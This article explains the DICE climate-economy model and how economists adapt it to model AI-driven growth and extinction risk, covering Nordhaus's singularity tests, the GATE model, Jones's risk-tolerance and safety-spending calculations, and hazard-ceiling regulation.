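# Climate-economy models such as DICE as templates for modelling AI growth and risk

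## How the DICE model of climate and the economy works

An integrated assessment model (IAM) combines knowledge from several fields, such as climate science and economics, in one framework for comparing policies. The best known is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, which the Yale economist William Nordhaus first developed around 1990. The United States and other governments have used it to put a money value on the harm done by carbon dioxide. More recently, researchers have borrowed its structure to study how much artificial intelligence might speed up economic growth, and how much risk of catastrophe that growth would be worth.

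In *Climate Change through the Lens of Macroeconomic Modeling*, Fernández-Villaverde, Gillingham and Scheidegger (2024) trace climate integrated assessment models (IAMs) back to work that Nordhaus published in 1979. They divide these models into three blocks. The economic block models the production of goods and greenhouse gases, the climate block calculates the warming those gases cause, and the damage block converts that warming into monetary losses. These losses feed back into the economic block by changing what the economy can produce next.

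DICE is a cost-benefit integrated assessment model (IAM). It compares the cost of cutting emissions with the damage the cuts prevent, both in money, to find the path that leaves people best off. Other IAMs, such as GCAM and TIAM, describe the energy system technology by technology and are suited to studying how to reach a given target. DICE has no energy sector and represents the cost of cutting emissions with a single curve. PARIS REINFORCE's *The Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy (DICE)* points out that such a curve cannot capture the range of options in the larger models. Nordhaus and his co-author Lint Barrage do, however, derive their curve from the results of detailed models.

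### Once round the loop

The current version is DICE-2023. Barrage and Nordhaus (2024) describe it equation by equation in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*. Their working-paper draft, *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (2023), gives most of the numbers used in the equations. The model treats the world as a single economy that produces a single good, and runs in five-year steps from 2020.

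**Output.** Capital K (machines, buildings and so on) and labour L make output Y, scaled by total factor productivity A, a catch-all for technology and know-how:

Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

The exponent 0.3 is the capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of capital. It also implies diminishing returns, since doubling the capital stock while holding everything else fixed raises output by only 23 percent. Saving alone therefore cannot keep income per head growing for long. Lasting growth has to come from A, and DICE's modellers set the path of A in advance, as they do for population, which levels off near 10.8 billion. On these assumptions, growth in income per head slows to 1.8 percent a year by 2100, according to *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026).

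**Emissions.** Output brings carbon dioxide with it:

E = (σY + land-use emissions) × (1 − μ)

Here σ is the carbon dioxide released per unit of output, which at first falls by 1.5 percent a year even without policy. The control rate μ, the model's climate policy variable, is the share of emissions that policy prevents, from 0 (no effort) to 1 (net zero). Other gases, such as methane, enter through a separate equation with the same μ.

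The land and oceans absorb some of the carbon dioxide emitted each year, but the fraction they absorb falls as cumulative emissions rise. Barrage and Nordhaus cite a comparison of carbon-cycle models in which 30 percent of a pulse of 100 billion tonnes of carbon was still in the air after a century, compared with 70 percent of a pulse of 5,000 billion tonnes. Each doubling of the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air eventually warms the planet by 3.0 °C. With the draft's parameters, about 1.7 °C of that warming has a time constant of four years. The other 1.3 °C is tied to the deep ocean and has a time constant of 236 years, so today's emissions continue to warm the planet for generations.

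**Damage.** The damage function is the equation that turns a physical change into a loss of economic output. In DICE it is a single term:

Ω = 0.003467 × T²

T is warming since 1765 in °C, and Ω is the fraction of output lost. The loss is 3.1 percent at 3 °C and 7.0 percent at 4.5 °C. Of the 3.1 percent, 1.6 percentage points come from a survey of published damage estimates, 1.0 from a study of climate tipping points, and 0.5 from the modellers' own judgement about what the literature leaves out. Nearly half of the estimate therefore depends on one study and the modellers' judgement. Barrage and Nordhaus fitted the curve for warming up to about 4 °C. They say that it is poorly suited to higher temperatures and that it doesn't account for how fast the temperature changes.

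**Abatement.** Cutting emissions costs output too:

Λ = θ × μ^2.6

The factor θ is the share of output it would cost to reach net zero. It falls from 11 percent in 2020 to 2.7 percent by 2100 as clean technology gets cheaper and the economy becomes less carbon-intensive. Because of the exponent, each additional cut costs more than the one before, so preventing half of emissions costs about a sixth as much as preventing all of them.

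**What is left.** Subtracting both losses gives net output Q, which people either consume (C) or invest (I):

Q = (1 − Λ)(1 − Ω)Y = C + I

Investment, plus whatever old capital has not worn out, becomes the capital stock of the next period, and the loop starts again.

### What the planner maximises

Two decisions in the loop are still open: how much to save and how much to abate. DICE hands both to a social planner, an imagined decision-maker who chooses saving and policy to maximise the welfare of everyone in the model. Welfare is a sum over all periods:

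W = Σ L × [c^(1−η) / (1−η)] × 1/(1+ρ)^t

DICE converts consumption per person (c) into utility, multiplies it by the number of people, reduces the result according to how many years (t) away it is, and adds up the results across all years.

Two parameters determine how much weight later generations get. The pure rate of time preference, ρ, is the yearly rate at which welfare counts for less only because it comes later. At 1 percent, the value in the 2023 draft, welfare a century from now has 37 percent of the weight it would have today. The elasticity of marginal utility, η (Barrage and Nordhaus write it ϕ), is how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as people grow richer. At the draft's value of 1.5, an extra dollar is worth about 35 percent as much to a person with twice the consumption. If the economy keeps growing, a high η therefore also lowers the weight of future consumption, because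 future people will be richer. Nobody can measure η directly, and Nordhaus has changed it over the years. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) gives it as 2 in the 2007 version and 1.45 in the 2016 version.

Many models of this type also use η to measure aversion to risk, and Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues label it that way when they write out DICE. But Barrage and Nordhaus use η only for trade-offs between years and between generations. They account for risk in the discount rate, the yearly rate at which future goods are marked down relative to goods today. The published DICE-2023 starts with a riskless return of 2 percent a year and adds half of a 5 percent risk premium, on the view that climate investments share about half of the economy's general risk. The resulting rate is 4.5 percent in the near term and declines over time.

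Barrage and Nordhaus explain in the draft that the maximisation can be read either as a simulation of what competitive markets would do or as a guide to what society ought to do. Much of the disagreement over DICE starts with their choice of ρ and η to fit market returns, which suits the first reading better than the second.

### What comes out

Barrage and Nordhaus solve the model under several policies. The baseline continues the policies of 2023, equivalent to a world carbon price that starts at about $6 a tonne and rises slowly. In the optimal run, the planner chooses the path and every country takes part. A third run also requires warming to stay below 2 °C.

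| | Warming in 2100 | Emissions prevented in 2050 | Output lost to damage in 2100 | Gain in wealth over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.6 °C | 10% | 4.4% | – |
| Optimal | 2.6 °C | 39% | 2.3% | $120 trillion |
| Below 2 °C | 2.0 °C | 55% | 1.4% | $107 trillion |

The carbon price reaches $115 a tonne by 2050 on the optimal path, compared with $200 under the 2 °C limit. In the official outputs reprinted in DICEModel.jl's *DICE2023 (single region) Results*, annual carbon dioxide emissions fall from 42.9 billion tonnes in 2020 to 15.9 billion in 2100 on the optimal path, but rise to 75.7 billion on the baseline.

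The planner accepts 2.6 °C of warming because damages rise smoothly, with no jump at 2 °C, so preventing the last few tenths of a degree would cost more than the damage it avoids. But 2.6 °C is only a rough optimum. The 2 °C path gives up only about a tenth of the net gain, and the 2 °C target also passes the cost-benefit test if the discount rate is a constant 2 percent or damages are three times as large.

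### One extra tonne

The social cost of carbon is the money value of the harm done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. To follow that tonne through the model's loop, suppose a power station emits it in 2020 and everything else in the baseline stays the same.

The tonne raises the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air by an amount that shrinks over time but does not reach zero on any timescale that matters here. This makes the planet very slightly warmer for centuries. In each of those years the damage function subtracts slightly more from output, and the extra loss is larger when the world is already hotter. Marginal damage is about 1.4 percent of output per degree at 2 °C and about 2.4 percent at 3.5 °C. Because damage is a share of output, a richer world also loses more dollars to the same warming. The social cost of carbon is the sum of the resulting losses in consumption,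 each discounted back to 2020.

In symbols it is a ratio:

SCC = −(∂W/∂E) / (∂W/∂C)

The numerator is the welfare lost through one more tonne of emissions, and the denominator is the welfare gained from one more dollar of consumption in the same year. The ratio expresses the welfare loss in dollars.

Barrage and Nordhaus estimate the social cost of a tonne of CO2 emitted in 2020 at $66 on the baseline path and $50 on the optimal path, where the world is cooler and extra warming does less harm. A rerun of the 1992 version of DICE gives $18. The discount rate matters more than anything else in the calculation. At 4 percent a year, a dollar lost eighty years from now counts for 4 cents, while at 2 percent it counts for 21 cents. A constant rate of 4 percent gives a social cost of $49, and a constant rate of 2 percent gives $176. Rennert and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive evidence implies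 a higher social cost of CO2*, used a separately built model with a near-term riskless rate of 2 percent and got $185. Different models can therefore produce similar estimates when they agree on discounting.

The planner also uses the social cost of carbon to decide when to stop abating. If preventing one more tonne costs $40 and avoids $50 of damage, it is worth doing. Scheidegger (2026), in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance*, derives from the planner's problem that at the optimum the cost of the last tonne prevented, the carbon tax and the social cost of carbon are all equal. The published figures for 2050 are close but not equal, with a carbon price of $115 and a social cost of $125.

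### The parts to replace for AI

The loop in DICE can also describe harms other than warming. An activity makes people richer but endangers them, a planner can restrain it at a cost, and welfare is a discounted sum. A modeller has to change four parts of this structure to apply it to AI.

Growth is the most obvious part of DICE to change for AI. DICE assumes that technology advances on a fixed schedule, but a model of AI needs to explain how AI affects that advance. DICE also has a poor record of projecting output. The 1992 version projected the temperature of 2015 almost exactly, but it put world output in 2100 at $109 trillion, compared with $816 trillion in the 2016 version. A change in how economists convert currencies explains a major part of the gap, but Barrage and Nordhaus still call the history of their output projections "a complete disaster". *GATE* (2025), an integrated assessment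 model (IAM) for AI automation, makes growth depend on investment in effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Ye and colleagues instead add a stock of AI capital to DICE-2023 and let it raise productivity and automate tasks. The harm in their model is still climate damage.

In DICE, the damage function reduces output by a fraction, and population follows a fixed path regardless of temperature, so the model cannot represent an event that kills everyone. Modelling a catastrophe of that kind requires a different kind of equation for harm.

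DICE's objective is also not designed to handle extinction. With η at 1.5, the utility formula gives a negative number at every level of consumption. This is harmless while the population is fixed, since only comparisons matter. But if extinction is possible, a world with no people would score zero, which is higher than any world with people. An AI model that includes extinction therefore needs a value for being alive, which DICE does not require.

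| Part | In DICE | What could stand there for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Source of growth | Productivity on a preset path, plus saving | Investment in computing power and AI capital that automates work and speeds up innovation |
| Source of harm | Warming, through a damage function that removes a share of output | A hazard rate: the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given period if it has not happened yet |
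| Policy lever | The control rate μ, or an equivalent carbon price | The pace of AI development, how long to let it run, or spending on safety |
| Objective | Discounted sum of utility, governed by ρ and η | The same sum, weighted by the chance of survival and with a value for being alive |

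## Modelling growth: Nordhaus's singularity tests and the GATE model

In DICE, technology follows a preset path. For AI, Nordhaus wrote a separate, much smaller model in which growth can speed up by itself as computers replace people. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, used it to look for signs of an economic singularity, a sharp and continuing acceleration of growth driven by information technology. An earlier draft, Nordhaus (2017), gives the equations and the numbers below. The model has no climate and no planner. It assumes people save a fixed share of their income and calculates only how fast output grows.

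### The growth equation

The economy has two inputs. Labour stands for everything that grows slowly, and information capital (computers, software and so on) gets better every year. Output growth is then

g(Y) = α × [g(A) + g(K)] + (1 − α) × g(L)

where g is a yearly growth rate, A is the quality of the capital, K is the amount of it, L is labour and α is the capital share. Growth is thus a weighted average of a fast input and a slow one, and α is the weight on the fast one.

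DICE fixes α at 0.3. Here α can change, and whether it rises or falls depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other.

If the elasticity is below one, computers are of little use without people to work alongside them. As capital accumulates, its share of income shrinks towards zero and output eventually grows only as fast as the labour force. Income per head stops rising, however fast chips improve. If the elasticity is exactly one, capital's share stays constant and growth settles at g(L) + [α/(1 − α)] × g(A). If it is above one, capital's share approaches 100 percent and output becomes proportional to A × K. Capital then produces more capital, which improves each year, so growth rises without limit.

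Suppose labour is constant, capital improves by 10 percent a year and the amount of capital grows by 4 percent. With a capital share of 0.3, output grows by 0.3 × 14 = 4.2 percent, and with a share of 0.8 it grows by 11.2 percent. Faster output growth also raises investment, so capital starts to grow faster. If the share stayed at 0.3, growth would settle at 4.3 percent, about where it began, but at 0.8 it would climb to 40 percent. When the elasticity is above one, the share keeps rising.

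Nordhaus simulated this case with constant labour, an elasticity of 1.25 and progress of 10 percent a year. Growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. It passes 20 percent a year, the threshold Nordhaus uses for a singularity, at about the time the capital share passes 80 percent. By year 80, wages are growing by 200 percent a year, even though almost all income goes to the owners of capital. Slower progress greatly delays the explosion but doesn't prevent it.

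The wait is long because the capital share rises much more slowly than capital per worker. With a constant elasticity of substitution σ between capital and labour, the ratio of capital income to labour income grows at (σ − 1)/σ times the growth rate of quality-adjusted capital per worker. For σ = 1.25 that factor is one fifth, so quality-adjusted capital per worker has to rise about 70,000-fold to move the capital share from 30 to 80 percent. In the early years the share would rise by only about 0.6 percentage points a year, and people living in such an economy would notice little for decades.

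The pace of innovation is constant in this simulation. Economists have also described another route to runaway growth, in which output funds research and research raises output with increasing returns. Nordhaus sets it aside because productivity growth has not accelerated and because the theory holds only if research effort does not run into diminishing returns.

### Six tests on American data

If the model is right, ordinary economic statistics should show signs of an approaching singularity. Nordhaus looked for six supply-side signs in US data up to about 2015.

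| Test | What Nordhaus found | Result | Time to singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between labour and capital above one | Close to one, and not reliably different from it | Ambiguous | – |
| Accelerating productivity growth | Peaked in the 1950s; 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative | – |
| Rising capital share | Up about 0.2 points a year since 1990 and 0.5 since 2000 | Positive | About 2100, ± 20 years |
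| Accelerating rise in capital relative to output | Slow fall since 1960 | Negative | – |
| Rising share of information capital | Rising, mostly through intellectual property | Positive | More than 100 years |
| Fast productivity growth that the statistics miss | No broad acceleration outside information technology | Negative | – |

The draft's summary table gives the third date as "100 years" rather than 2100. The text is more reliable, because a share of around 40 percent in 2015, rising by 0.47 percentage points a year, reaches 80 percent in about 85 years, or around 2100.

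Nordhaus also tested whether consumers were spending a growing part of their budgets on goods whose prices fall fast, such as electronics, which would make total consumption grow faster. Across 89 categories of American spending since 1929, he found a slight shift away from such goods, which slows growth by about 0.1 percent a year. Even a strong shift toward them would not have pointed to a singularity, since total growth could never exceed the rate in the fastest-growing sector.

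Nordhaus concluded that the singularity is not near. The productivity test is the best support for this conclusion, because the theory is about faster productivity growth. The other evidence is weaker than the table suggests. All the model's results depend on the elasticity, and the data provide little if any evidence about it. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) adds that the elasticity is still in dispute and may not be stable.

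The capital share is also hard to interpret. Nordhaus warns that part of its rise may reflect housing or mismeasurement, and *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* gives a similar warning about housing and company markups. Yet the measured rise of about 0.5 points a year is close to the 0.6 points in the early years of Nordhaus's simulation. The test therefore does little to distinguish an economy several decades from runaway growth from one with expensive housing.

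### The tests in 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* presents the Transformation Tracker, a set of 12 indicators that the lab updates monthly. The lab keeps three of Nordhaus's tests: productivity growth, the capital share and the share of information capital. It leaves out the elasticity of substitution and unmeasured productivity because timely, consistent estimates are hard to get, though it plans to add the latter.

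It also drops the ratio of capital to output, which Nordhaus expected to rise. The lab grants that some kinds of capital may multiply before output does, but argues that each unit of capital would eventually produce more, so the ratio would fall. Nordhaus's own equations partly support the lab. Once output is proportional to A × K, output per machine rises with A. Capital rises relative to output only when measured in "efficiency units", which count one machine as two if it is twice as good, and even then the ratio rises only up to a ceiling. Whether the test should look for a rising or a falling ratio therefore depends on how well statisticians adjust for quality.

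As of July 1, 2026, two of the 12 indicators, the capital share and the share of software and research in business assets, gave strong evidence of a transformation. Real interest rates, electricity generation and two further measures of information capital gave mild evidence. The other six, including growth in output, labour productivity and total factor productivity, were neutral.

The lab compares each series with what would have been likely if its trend had gone flat in 2010, so a series can score as strong just by continuing to rise as it did before. Both strong indicators fit this pattern. The lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

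One objection is that such statistics lag far behind what AI can do. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) cites research finding that the length of the software tasks AI can complete, measured by the time they take human engineers, has grown exponentially since 2019. The productivity figures show no comparable growth. The lab deliberately chose direct measures of economic impact over leading indicators, and Nordhaus's simulation also shows little change for decades before growth accelerates.

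The objection seems right. The neutral readings are good evidence that AI had not transformed the American economy by mid-2026, but weak evidence about the next ten years. The objection can't explain flat productivity indefinitely, though. If capability keeps climbing and output does not follow, something else is probably holding output back.

Farboodi and colleagues instead challenge the theory behind the first test. They model an economy of many tasks, which can be strong complements, so that more of one is worth little without more of the others. Within each task, however, capital can fully replace labour, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Production generates data as a by-product, and this data makes capital better at the tasks it already does and cheaper than labour for new ones.

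Farboodi and colleagues prove that growth explodes in finite time when data and capital both accumulate, even if tasks are strongly complementary, returns to extra data diminish steeply and capital wears out quickly. Labour never has to be easy to replace across the economy as a whole. An economist who measured the aggregate elasticity of substitution before the explosion could therefore find a value below one, and Nordhaus's first test would wrongly suggest that no singularity was coming.

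The result is a theorem about a stylised economy and gives no date. Automation can also be slow in this economy. If the capital stock does not grow, labour's share of tasks shrinks only as a power of time, leaving a long tail of work that people still do more cheaply than machines. When automation becomes complete, wages stagnate in the long run, whereas they boom in Nordhaus's simulation.

### How GATE turns investment into growth

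Nordhaus's model takes the improvement of computers as given. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, built the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous (GATE) model to explain that improvement. *GATE* describes three modules that form a loop, much like the blocks of DICE.

In the GATE model, investment goes into chips, research on better chips and research on better algorithms, all of which increase effective compute. Better chips help only once someone buys them, while a better algorithm improves every chip already installed. Returns to research diminish as chips and algorithms approach their limits.

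With the model's default settings, building costs rise with roughly the fourth power of the rate of expansion, and 30 percent of the chips wear out each year. Heat ultimately limits computing to 2 × 10^38 operations a year, a figure Epoch AI derives by assuming that computing can use 1 percent of the energy the Earth receives from the sun.

**From effective compute to automated tasks.** In GATE, AI can do more tasks as the largest training run grows. The default settings in Epoch AI's documentation are 5 × 10^25 operations for the largest run at the start of 2025 and 10^36.5 for full automation. AI automates few additional tasks until the largest run reaches about 10^30.5 operations. From there, each tenfold increase automates roughly another sixth of the tasks not yet automated at the start.

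Using about a hundred times more computing power to run a model can substitute for a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train it. The remaining computing power runs "digital workers". The number of these workers on a task is the computing power assigned to it divided by the amount needed to match one person.

The figure of 10^36.5 comes from a 2020 estimate based on comparisons with the human brain and evolution, and Epoch AI considers anything from 10^33 to 10^41 plausible. The timing of everything in the model therefore depends on a number that could be off by a factor of several thousand or more.

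**From automation to output and back.** People and digital workers together make up effective labour, T, which combines with ordinary capital K and with a fixed factor F such as land:

Y = A × T^(1−α−μ) × K^α × F^μ

Here A is constant and μ is the weight of the fixed factor. Tasks are complements, so the ones that only people can do limit the gain from automating the others. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half (chosen for illustration) and every automated task has unlimited digital workers. If displaced people move freely to the remaining work, automating half the tasks raises effective labour fourfold, and automating 90 percent raises it a hundredfold. If nobody can move, the figures are two and ten. Most of the gain comes when only a few tasks still need people.

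A social planner then divides output between consumption, ordinary capital and AI to maximise a discounted objective like the one in DICE. The investment in AI goes back into the first module.

GATE and *Data-Driven Automation* thus produce fast growth in the same way. In both, machines replace people completely within a task, even though tasks do not easily replace one another. Investment can therefore increase the supply of labour, the input that limits growth in Nordhaus's equation.

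### Results and the missing trillions

*GATE* gives annual growth during automation of 2 to 20 times the recent average of 3 percent, or roughly 6 to 60 percent. The upper part of that range is well above Nordhaus's threshold. Investment in computing may exceed 10 percent of world output, about 50 times the level when the paper was written, and most of it comes before AI brings in much revenue. Even with modest returns to research, the world in the model has enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

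Some of GATE's results follow directly from its assumptions. Epoch AI assumes that every task can be automated with enough computing power, and that the planner knows this. It describes the outputs as conditional on such assumptions, not as its own forecasts.

Epoch AI admits that one of GATE's results is plainly wrong. With the default settings, the model's planner immediately allocates 20 percent of world output to AI, nearly $20 trillion a year. That is about a hundred times the roughly $200 billion that the major AI companies spent in 2024, according to the estimate Epoch AI uses as the model's starting point.

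Epoch AI's example of the cause is GATE's assumption that AI without a body can replace people at every task, when much work would also need robots. Certainty probably matters as well, since real investors don't know whether full automation is possible. They also collect only part of the benefit of their research. GATE has optional settings for both problems, and each leads to less investment. In one, investors start out unsure how many tasks AI can automate and revise their beliefs as automation proceeds. The other reduces the return on research.

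Other simplifications lower GATE's growth estimates. The model leaves out technological progress outside AI, including any that AI might cause by speeding up science. *GATE* concedes that this may make its estimates too conservative. Including this progress would often make consumption infinite in finite time, which is hard to handle in a model whose planner adds up utility over all future years. GATE also produces no wages or interest rates, so nobody can check it against market prices.

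### What the reviewers objected to, and the harms

Epoch AI published two outside reviews of the model, one favourable and one critical. The favourable reviewer praises the treatment of physical limits and bottlenecks, but worries mainly that the model uses a single fixed number for how well human and AI work fit together. AI that first does routine work for experts might later supervise or replace them, and the reviewer thinks this shift could change the model's predictions about automation.

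Ryan Greenblatt, who spent about three hours on the paper, thought the model was far too conservative. He argued that its assumptions amount to ignoring AI that works much faster or better than any person, for example on research or on building chip factories. The website's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his median expectation. The reviewers therefore disagree about whether the model is too aggressive or too conservative, and the evidence to settle this does not exist yet. The default spending figure is far too high, but that error is little evidence of how fast growth would be once AI could do most work.

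The favourable reviewer also notes that companies developing AI do not bear the full cost of political instability, biological hazards or losing control of weapons. Economists usually assume that firms do too little research, because others share the benefits. The reviewer notes that with AI, firms might do too much, and slowing down could be good for society.

GATE cannot address that question, because it has no counterpart to the damage function in DICE. In the model, heat from computing limits how much computing the world can do but harms nobody. Workers who lose their jobs can be stuck without new ones, which lowers output, but the planner's objective depends only on the consumption of an average household, so it makes no difference who loses. The model omits misuse, loss of control, war and extinction, and *GATE* does not list them among its limitations. Users can cap the size of training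 runs or tax chips to imitate regulation, but in the baseline model a binding cap can only make the planner worse off, because there is no danger for the cap to reduce.

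## Modelling harm: damage functions, extinction risk and hazard limits

GATE has no equation for harm. Researchers have modelled harm from AI in four quite different ways, and the choice largely determines which questions they can use a model to answer.

| Way of representing harm | What goes in | What comes out | Where the numbers come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate damage from AI | The growth and emissions that AI brings | Extra warming, and the share of AI's gains lost | DICE-2023, published estimates, past industrial revolutions |
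| A chance of extinction | Risk, the value of life, η | The highest risk worth taking, or the best level of safety spending | Official US values of life; assumed risks |
| Limits on monthly hazard | Risk at full speed, a rival's distance behind, the productivity of safety research | Whether a risk limit and a deadline can both hold | One forecasting group's judgments |
| A ranking across many risks | Probabilities, plus the cost and effect of each countermeasure | Risk reduction per dollar | Risk analysis and expert judgment, with large gaps for AI |

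### AI inside the climate damage function

The smallest change is to keep DICE's damage function and add AI around it. In the DICE-AI model of Ye and colleagues, AI raises growth and also affects the climate in three ways. AI capital, such as data centres, causes more emissions per dollar than other capital. AI's output makes the whole economy less carbon-intensive. And AI helps societies adapt, for instance through better flood warnings, so damage falls as AI capital accumulates:

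D = [0.58 + 0.42 × (K₀/K)^0.17] × damage in DICE

K is the stock of AI capital and K₀ is its starting value. Adaptation can remove at most 42 percent of the damage, and that maximum would cut the loss at 3 °C of warming from 3.1 to 1.8 percent of output.

Ye and colleagues model two growth cases. In one, AI resembles earlier information technology, and they take the numbers from published estimates of its productivity gains. In the other, AI resembles an industrial revolution. Direct evidence for that case is scarce, so they match growth to that of the first three industrial revolutions.

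| | Like information technology | Like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in income per head in 2100 (1.8% without AI) | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| Extra warming by 2100, current climate policy | 0.1 °C | 0.8 °C |
| Share of AI's gains lost, current climate policy | About a fifth | About a quarter |
| Share lost with the optimal carbon tax | 3.6% | 1.1% |
| Share lost with a 2 °C limit | 10.6% | 3.0% |

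The share lost is relative to a hypothetical world where AI brings its benefits without extra warming. A carbon tax protects most of the gains, and climate policy also makes AI a better investment. In the industrial-revolution case, the planner puts 12.7 percent of output into AI by 2100 under a 2 °C limit, compared with 5.1 percent under current policy, because a less damaged economy earns more from its AI capital.

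The loss of a quarter is the least reliable of these figures because it comes from a scenario with more than 4 °C of warming, beyond the range for which DICE's damage curve was designed. Ye and colleagues also find that the choice of damage function affects their results more than any of their assumptions about AI's own emissions. The growth rates are inputs, so the model does not predict which case is likely.

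### A chance of extinction in place of lost output

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones models harm as a chance that everyone dies rather than as lost output, and asks when faster growth is worth that chance. The figures here come from the 2023 working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*.

Suppose AI makes consumption grow at a rate g and carries a yearly extinction risk δ. Society chooses how many years, T, to let it run. To keep things simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and survivors then consume the same amount for ever. The planner maximises the chance of survival times the utility of the consumption reached:

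e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Utility is the DICE formula plus a constant, which supplies the value of being alive that DICE lacks. It is best to stop when

v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / [u′(c) × c]

Here v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is about 6 in the United States today, where a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000.

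If AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, g/δ is 10, so AI should run until v has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on η, the elasticity of marginal utility (Jones writes it γ). With η at 1, v rises with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption has to grow 55-fold. That takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With η at 2, v rises linearly with consumption, so a 57 percent increase is enough, which takes 4.5 years and carries a total risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, g/δ is 5, below the starting v of 6, and AI should not run at all at either value of η. Jones calls the 1 and 2 percent figures "completely made up".

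The results differ so much because utility has a ceiling when η is above 1. With η at 2 and today's consumption set to 1, the utility of consumption c is 7 − 1/c. Utility is 6 today and approaches 7 as consumption grows, so even unlimited wealth would raise it by only a sixth.

Jones's second model has a one-time risk, ordinary growth of 2 percent a year without AI, and the possibility that AI also halves death rates. It gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting:

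| η | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

For anyone with η at 2 or more, longer life matters far more than wealth. Extra years do not lose value the way extra dollars do, and they can be weighed directly against a risk of death. But the large numbers in the last column depend on a strong assumption, that AI doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

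People also differ in η and in income. The poor gain more from extra consumption and would accept more risk. In SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), Jones points out that the entrepreneurs building AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. The model's planner also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones grants that many people would disagree and that their view could lower the acceptable risk.

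### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes the development of AI as given and asks how much society should spend to make it safer. Jones starts with the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people pay for a small reduction in their risk of death divided by the size of that reduction. US government agencies use a value of about $10 million.

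Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is then worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person. That is more than a year's output per person, about $85,000, but it protects all of a person's remaining years. Spread over two decades, it comes to $5,000 a year, or roughly 5 percent of GDP.

This would be the right amount to pay for removing the whole risk. What is worth spending in practice depends on what the money achieves, so Jones adds an equation for that:

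δ(x) = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × e^(−αx)]

Spending x lowers the risk from δ₀ towards a floor, and φ is the share of the risk that spending can remove. In the baseline, the risk is 1 percent over a decade, half of it is removable, and spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. This calculation counts only people alive today. Giving weight to one future generation of the same size raises the optimal spending to 29.5 percent of GDP.

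Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk uniformly from 0 to 2 percent and giving similarly wide ranges to the other uncertain inputs. Average spending was 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. These shares depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they are not the odds that safety spending is worthwhile.

Spending nothing is best when this product is below 1:

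(share of removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate) × (years available) × (value of the removable risk, in years of GDP)

In the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the product would be 0.3 and the first dollar would be wasted. The first dollar would also be wasted if spending could remove only a fifth as much of the risk, or were only a fifth as effective.

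The case for spending something is therefore fairly robust, but the amount is not. In a rougher calculation, Jones assumes that 1 percent more spending lowers the risk by at least 0.01 percent of its level, which gives spending of 1.8 percent of GDP. In the full baseline, Jones assumes that the same increase lowers the risk by 0.275 percent, and the resulting amount is almost nine times as large.

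In his conference comments, *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (dated 2023, evidently by mistake), the economist Danial Lashkari calls Jones's paper "admirably bold" but questions its comparison with Covid-19. Jones had noted that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in the face of a 0.3 percent mortality risk. Lashkari replies that the pandemic's deaths and costs were clear, while the risk from AI is more speculative. Climate change also has more predictable trends and more concrete catastrophes than AI, yet the United States spends only about 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP on limiting it.

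Lashkari's most damaging point may be that safety spending is hard to separate from AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how AI develops. Jones's two papers treat the pace of AI and the safety budget as separate choices, but in practice they may be a single choice. Lashkari also asks whether extinction is the same as the death of every individual, and whether a planner who does not know the probabilities should prepare for the worst plausible one.

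### A monthly limit on danger

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, avoids the value of life altogether. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, borrows from environmental economics, where models of catastrophe make the hazard rate depend on a stock that a planner controls. Gan adds a second stock, safety knowledge, which lowers the hazard:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(−S)

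F is the capability of the best model. The first term, h, is the danger of having that model in use, which adds up month by month. The second term is the danger of each step to a stronger model, which depends on how far capability advances, not how long it takes. S is safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves the hazard. A laboratory builds S with computing power that it could otherwise use to serve customers or train stronger models.

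A regulator promises that the monthly hazard will never exceed a set level (the risk ceiling). It also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than a set number of months late (the development deadline), so that a rival cannot overtake. Whether it can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows.

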